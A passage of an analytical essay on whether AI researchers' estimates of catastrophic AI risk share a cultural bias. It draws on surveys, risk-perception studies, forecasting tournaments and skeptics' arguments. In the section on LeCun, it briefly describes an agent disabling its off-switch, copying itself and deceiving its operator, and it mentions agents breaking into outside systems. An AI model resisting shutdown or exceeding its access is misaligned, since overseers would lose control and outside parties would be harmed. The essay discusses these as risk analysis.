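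Such a wide spread still leaves room for a shared pull of moderate size. Suppose the typical shared error is a factor of three in the odds, so that if the right answer is 10%, the typical answer might be 3.6%. In log odds the shared error is then about 1.1, and with a personal spread of 2.4 this gives

ρ = 1.1² / (1.1² + 2.4²) ≈ 0.17

At that correlation, a survey of any size provides at most about as much information as six independent practitioners would. Nobody knows whether three is the right factor, but a culture could bias the profession's views by that much and survey respondents would still disagree about almost everything.

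The bell-curve model also gives a rough estimate of the rise since 2023. The median went from 5% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by 2.1. If every researcher's odds had risen that much, the mean would have gone from 16.2% to about 23%. It reached only 18.3%, which corresponds to multiplying everyone's odds by about 1.3. The smaller multiplier is probably closer to what happened because the median moves in jumps, though the two rounds also drew different respondents.

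Even if estimates did change across the whole profession, culture need not be the cause. In the model of shared error, the average answer changes when new evidence changes the right answer or when the shared error changes, and a survey measures only the total. Researchers saw much better AI systems during 2024. People who reasoned well about those systems would have raised their estimates at the same time, and so would people following a fashion. The median date for high-level machine intelligence came forward another five years, to 2042, which suggests that respondents were reacting at least partly to what the systems could do. The share who favored much slower development also rose, from 5% to 9%.

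Those dates contain an obvious shared error. When AI Impacts asked in the same survey round when machines could take over every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The definitions differ somewhat, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. But if the two dates ought to be close, at least one median is wrong by about 28 years or more. Much of that error must be shared by the respondents, since individual errors largely cancel in a large group. The shared error need not come from culture, because the wording of a question can bias a thousand people's answers in the same direction.

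Surveys of different people in different years can't show whether any individual's views changed, but Gates's interviews give some idea. Five or six months afterward, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Field's five-minute readings produced no clear change. Gates's participants were reporting to the person who had tried to interest them in the subject, so some may have been polite, and "a lasting effect" could be small. Still, if the profession's culture had settled the matter, it would be surprising for half of a random group to report a lasting effect after a single conversation.

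### Toxicologists, nuclear waste and missiles

Researchers who study how experts perceive risk have looked for the same influences in older professions. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public about their general attitudes to chemical risk and about basic ideas, such as whether a small dose of a harmful substance is itself harmful. The toxicologists' views differed greatly from the public's, and toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

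All these toxicologists had learned the same science, so their training can't explain why their views differed by employer. Either working for a chemical company changed how they saw chemicals, or people who already thought chemicals fairly safe went to work there, and the survey can't show which.

Kraus and her coauthors also found toxicologists sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. Toxicology depends on that inference, yet toxicologists disagreed about it despite their common education. AI researchers face a similar problem when they use today's systems to predict the behavior of much more capable ones, so it's not very surprising that they are divided too.

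In *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. Regardless of discipline, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organizations or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

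This result is the best evidence from outside AI that a discipline can shift its members' judgments of risk in one direction. If biologists and physicists disagree on average about how dangerous a waste site is, at least one discipline shares an error, and interviewing more physicists will not remove it. The result doesn't show that the physicists were wrong. They knew more about radioactive decay, while the biologists knew more about how radiation affects living tissue. Some of the disagreement was about values, since no measurement can settle how much risk people may impose on others. With more than a thousand respondents, a statistically significant difference can still be small compared with the disagreement within each discipline.

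The closest parallel for AI would be a survey that asked machine learning researchers, economists, security engineers and biologists the same question about catastrophic risk. Its organizers would have to give everyone the same briefing first, or respondents from different fields might disagree only because some knew less about AI.

Donald MacKenzie (1990) found a more complicated pattern in *Inventing Accuracy*, his history of nuclear missile guidance, for which he interviewed many of the people involved. Those who designed and tested the guidance systems knew where the evidence was weak. For example, the military tested missiles along routes quite different from those they would fly in a war. People who were committed to the missiles but hadn't helped produce the evidence, such as managers and users, had the fewest doubts. Opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons had the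 most. MacKenzie drew a graph of doubt against distance from the production of the knowledge. The curve starts fairly high, dips and then rises steeply, and he called the dip the "certainty trough". The graph summarizes his interviews schematically and has no numerical scale, so it can't be tested very strictly.

If the trough exists in AI, the people most confident that AI is controllable should be those who use or manage it without studying how it fails. The engineers at ordinary companies whom the surveys miss may well be in this group. Staff at the leading laboratories seem to be more worried than academics, which also fits the trough. But many academics build and study AI systems too, so the trough alone doesn't explain why they would worry less than laboratory staff.

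The people nearest the evidence aren't always the best judges of it. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen studied scientists who build computer models of the climate and found that some had become attached to their own models. Some outside users, who had more experience with real weather data, saw the models' weaknesses better. So MacKenzie's graph is a reason to ask how close someone is to the evidence before weighing their confidence, but it doesn't show whether being close made them right.

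### How to measure the correlation

Nobody can yet check whether practitioners are right about catastrophic AI risk, but they also make forecasts that can soon be checked. A record of many such forecasts by the same people would show how strongly their errors are correlated.

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, on questions such as how well AI would perform on research engineering tasks by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's reported score of 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast made before the announcement. More than half of those earlier forecasters had therefore erred in the same direction, by guessing too low.

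A common miss isn't proof of a common bias, however. Even perfect forecasters would have been caught out together if o3 was a real surprise. To remove bad luck of this kind, a study needs a second group, such as experienced forecasters with no machine learning background, who answer the same questions. A person's error on question k is then

error = Uₖ + Sₖ + e

where Uₖ is the surprise that hits everyone, Sₖ is the error that the person's profession shares, and e is the person's own. For each pair of people, the researchers multiply the two errors together and average the products over all the questions. If the errors have no general tendency to run high or low, two people in the same profession will have an average product of υ² + τ², where υ² is the variance of the surprises and τ² that of the profession's shared error. For two people from different professions, only υ² remains. Subtracting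 one from the other gives τ², and with it ρ.

Suppose the average product is 0.9 within machine learning and 0.5 between machine learning and the other group, and the average squared error of a single practitioner is 4.5. Then τ² is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and the personal variance σ² is 4.5 − 0.9, or 3.6. This makes ρ 0.4/4.0, or 0.1, so a large survey is worth at most ten independent practitioners. Without the comparison group, researchers would have counted the surprises as shared error and calculated ρ as 0.9/4.5, or 0.2, which would make the survey worth at most five.

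The number of questions matters much more than the number of people. With K unrelated questions, the standard error of an estimated shared variance is at least √(2/K) times the variance, which is 45% for ten questions, 20% for fifty and 10% for two hundred. Real questions are seldom unrelated, since one strong new model can make forecasts on a dozen benchmarks wrong at once. A study would therefore need questions from many areas and several years.

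The Forecasting Research Institute already runs something close to this design. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* describes how the institute collects numerical forecasts about AI from experts, experienced forecasters and the public and scores their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026 it also asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. If the institute recorded where its experts trained, who employs them and which researchers they rely on, it could look for the sources of any error they share. It could also check whether the experts most prone to that error give unusually low or high estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

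The weak point is using people's forecasts on settled questions to infer how well they judge an unsettled one. Someone may misjudge benchmark scores for reasons that have no bearing on whether people can control advanced AI. Researchers could make the forecasting questions more relevant by asking about failures of control, such as whether a company will report by a given date that an AI agent broke into outside systems, or whether a model will pass a safety test and later do what the test was meant to rule out. At fifty unrelated questions a year, a panel would need at least four years to reduce the standard error to 10%.

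## Shared competence or shared bias

Physicists learn from the same textbooks and repeat the same classic experiments, and hardly anyone finds their agreement about magnetism suspicious. A defender of machine learning practitioners can argue that they deserve the same trust. On this view, people who study a subject together come to agree because they learn the same true things, and an outsider who attributes their agreement to "culture" may have noticed only that they share an education.

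The reply is a good one, and it shows that a low effective number of judgments can be harmless. Suppose physics teaching gets textbook questions right 999 times in 1,000, and every student believes what it teaches. A thousand physicists who agree are then worth one independent judgment, but that judgment has a likelihood ratio of 999. If machine learning training gave the right answer about catastrophic AI risk 60% of the time, a thousand practitioners who believed it would provide a ratio of only 1.5. So the reply works if practitioners would have learned something different about catastrophic AI risk had the truth been different.

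If a physics textbook gives the wrong formula for the force between two magnets, students' measurements won't match it and motors designed with it won't turn, so someone eventually corrects the book. Practical failures like these also expose errors in machine learning, but only on some questions.

### What practitioners get feedback on

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk combines knowledge of how current systems work, a forecast of what future systems will be able to do, and a judgment about how companies, governments and attackers will behave.

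Practitioners get regular feedback only on current systems. An engineer who misunderstands why a model fails will change the wrong thing, and the next training run will often show the mistake within days. When practitioners agree about what today's models do and why, they deserve much the same trust as physicists do.

Feedback on long-range forecasts takes years, and few practitioners write their forecasts down. The record of those who did is mixed, but professional forecasters haven't clearly done better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought AI experts together with "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on other subjects. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account from You On AI Field Guide, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters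 had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

Ordinary machine learning work gives practitioners almost no feedback on how institutions and adversaries behave. Someone can spend a career training models without learning whether a company would delay a profitable product that failed a safety test, or whether a government would notice a dangerous product in time. Security engineers learn from real attackers, and historians and political scientists study how institutions fail, but nobody, including safety researchers, has feedback on human extinction.

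If someone multiplies a probability for each of these parts, the least accurate estimates cause most of the error in the result. Suppose the technical estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the other two by a factor of 4 each, and the errors are unrelated. The product is then typically off by a factor of about 7.4. Perfect technical knowledge would reduce this only to 7.1. Practitioners' expertise still matters a great deal for particular premises, such as whether a training method tends to give a model goals that nobody intended, but it helps much less with the final number.

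### When a belief's origin counts against it

Finding the cause of a belief doesn't discredit it. White's *You just believe that because* (2010) gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and is also a good reason for it. Cases are more difficult when the cause isn't a reason. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the one Kelly used, G. A. Cohen's suspicion that he held a philosophical view only because he had studied at Oxford rather than Harvard.

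White doubts that such discoveries do much to undermine a belief by themselves. He thinks Cohen should instead be troubled that intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him. He also fears that if people needed independent proof of their own reliability before trusting their reasoning, they would have to give up nearly all their beliefs.

Vavova replies with a thought experiment. You read some data on pet therapy and find it convincing. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants hidden images that made them misread the data as favorable, and that they can't reveal which half you were in. You may have read the data correctly, but you can't use your conclusion that pet therapy works as evidence that you were in the unaffected half. There is now a 50% chance that you misread the data, whether or not anyone disagrees with you.

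Her principle, slightly simplified, can serve as a test:

1. Find a factor that influenced the belief but has no bearing on its truth.
2. Set aside the belief and the arguments and evidence for it.
3. Ask whether what remains gives good reason to think the belief is mistaken.
4. If it does, revise the belief as far as possible.

The test requires a reason to suspect error rather than proof of reliability, so it avoids the general skepticism that worries White. The qualifier "as far as possible" matters because people who don't know which way an influence has biased their judgment may be unable to correct for it.

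The test gives only a weak reason to doubt views formed through machine learning training. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard equally good, yet their students reached opposite conclusions, so something was leading one group astray. Nobody has found such a pair of groups for catastrophic AI risk, since many safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. A practitioner whose courses never mentioned catastrophic AI risk is probably in a gray case, and reading the arguments would be a sensible response.

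The benchmark-based standard of evidence fails the test more clearly, but only among people who treat an unmeasured danger as improbable. They can recognize that mistake without knowing anything about AI. Practitioners who decline to give a probability are not making it.

Memories of failed predictions are mostly a legitimate reason for skepticism, because the failures are evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. That evidence is weak, so a person who relies on it should ask how much it proves. Fear of looking foolish to colleagues is not a legitimate reason, since it has no bearing on when such AI will arrive.

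A researcher's salary has no bearing on whether AI poses a catastrophic risk, and the history of tobacco research gives an independent reason to expect money to distort judgment. But staff at the leading laboratories seem to lean toward concern and academics toward skepticism. An employee who knows only that their job may have biased them can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

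### Two skeptical arguments

A reader who gives a thousand skeptics the weight of only ten still has to answer their arguments. Two of the best known come from computer scientists who know current systems well.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects the picture of AI as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. A normal technology can still have large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

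Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate this with language models as the invention, an AI code editor as the product and people making simple apps as early adoption. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulators change slowly. They also argue that a system would have to prove reliable at less important tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early.

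"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. It argues that drastic measures meant to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience is attractive because it would help on either view of AI, though it would help less in a catastrophe that left no survivors.

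*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But it argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is normal. The objection has some force, because effects can start gradually and then speed up. The argument about reliability could also fail for a system that behaves well in minor tasks but differently once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger for the next decade or two than for the long run.

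Yann LeCun's case is about how to build AI. He has argued for years that language models lack an adequate model of the physical world and can't plan properly, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. In 2022 he proposed a different design, in which a system predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one that best meets its built-in objectives. Engineers could add safety constraints to those objectives and improve them over time, much as they made jet engines reliable. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he also argued that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and doesn't follow from intelligence. Consistent with these arguments, he called the fear of a takeover overblown in 2026 remarks that TVW reported.

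The usual objection is instrumental convergence. The agent in the earlier off-switch example had no urge to dominate, yet it gave up five points to disable the switch because running forever was worth 100. LeCun would answer by changing the objectives, and this works in the example, since any penalty above 99 points makes the agent leave the switch alone. But the penalty must also cover copying itself to another machine, deceiving the operator and every other way of staying on. The dispute is therefore about whether engineers can specify and test such constraints before a failure becomes irreversible. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 show that current constraints are inadequate, although LeCun can reply that those agents were built on the language models he wants to replace.

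Neither argument depends on how many practitioners agree with it. If every other skeptic changed their mind, adoption would be no faster and safety constraints would be no harder to write. A flaw in LeCun's case would also remain however many people supported him. Shared bias still matters only where readers can't judge a premise themselves and must rely on experts, as most would on what language models can learn about the physical world.

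### The same discount for the concerned

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody gave less than 5%.

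These leaders also have a professional culture. Many know one another, read the same essays and work for organizations that exist because someone considered the danger serious. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their views, recommended memos by prominent members of the group and then polled the attendees. A defender of the survey replied that many attendees had thought about these questions long before, and had probably answered before reading the memos. The memos may therefore not have influenced the answers, but someone who put the risk at 0.1% would still be unlikely to lead an organization founded on concern about it.

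The leaders agree with one another more than AI researchers do. If the log odds of their answers follow a bell curve, the spread of the middle half implies a standard deviation of about 1.3, compared with about 2.4 for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. This could be due to better knowledge, common influences or the selection of attendees, and the answers alone can't show which.

The gap between the groups is also smaller than public arguments suggest. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, the median answer to the general question was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, while the leaders' 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. That is a factor of three, so a shared error of that size in either group would account for all of it. Against the 2023 median of 5%, the factor would be about six. (The general question had no time limit, which makes either comparison rough.)

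An example shows the effect of discounting only one side. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, then halves the odds for each independent skeptic and doubles them for each independent worrier. At face value, the skeptics count as six independent judgments and the worriers as four. The reader then learns that the members of each group share sources, and considers halving both counts.

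| What the reader does | Effect of skeptics | Effect of worriers | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts nobody | None | None | 10% |
| Counts both groups in full | Odds ÷ 64 | Odds × 16 | 2.7% |
| Halves both groups | Odds ÷ 8 | Odds × 4 | 5.3% |
| Halves only the skeptics | Odds ÷ 8 | Odds × 16 | 18% |
| Halves only the worriers | Odds ÷ 64 | Odds × 4 | 0.7% |

Halving the weight given to both groups moves the estimate from 2.7% back toward the reader's initial 10%. Halving it for only one group gives either 18% or 0.7%, and the difference comes entirely from which group the reader chooses. The initial 10% isn't neutral either, because it depends on where the reader learned about AI.

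A fair reader may discount some groups' opinions more than others. Vavova imagines that charismatic teachers might have more influence in small, concentrated communities, which would be a reason to trust one school's graduates less than another's. By that reasoning, 59 leaders from one meeting might deserve a larger discount than the 1,580 researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2024 round. But the leaders have probably spent far more time on the question, and a discount for dependence doesn't account for the quality of each judgment. Adjusting for either factor is legitimate if the reader has evidence for the adjustment and would make it whichever way it moved the result.

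### What eight weeks of argument left in dispute

If the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The skeptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk. These figures cover only extinction or an unrecoverable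 collapse, so they aren't comparable with estimates that include disempowerment.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, since each group could summarize the other's arguments. Both also expected AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. They continued to disagree about four things:

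- how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant area;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Machine learning expertise bears directly on the first two, though practitioners have little feedback on long-range forecasts. It contributes much less to the last two.

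Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a severe outcome (extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being) at 30%, against 40% for the concerned group. A person can therefore be extremely skeptical about catastrophic risk this century but still quite worried about the next thousand years.

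Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and two were experts in the field. People without a career in machine learning can therefore reach a far lower estimate of the risk than the typical AI researcher, which counts against treating that profession's culture as the main source of skepticism. But superforecasters have habits of their own, and the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

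The participants also looked for forecasting questions whose answers would bring them closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another very informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new information, and less likely because people want to conform. In either case, members of a group would tend to change their minds together.

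The study was small, and its organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so ordinary practitioners might well be easier to persuade. But it is good evidence that informed people can understand each other's arguments and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred in their estimates of the risk.

### An explanation that could fail

*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people say by attributing biases to them. A debunker can do this to anyone. They can say that practitioners are protecting their careers, that people worried about AI have read too much science fiction, and that superforecasters can't imagine anything that hasn't happened before. If a researcher's estimate of the risk rises, the debunker can blame fashion, and if it stays low, they can blame denial. Neither outcome supports an explanation that fits both equally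 well.

Anyone who proposes a cultural explanation for this skepticism should state in advance what evidence would count against it. For example, researchers could ask machine learning students to estimate catastrophic AI risk in their first week and again at graduation, and do the same with statistics students of similar ability. If the training makes people skeptical, the machine learning students' estimates should fall relative to the others'. If their estimates are lower from the start and the gap never changes, self-selection explains the gap better.

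The same kind of test would work for people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. AI safety fellowships could follow applicants who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one. If only the winners become more worried, the fellowship probably changed their minds, though it may have done so by teaching them something true.
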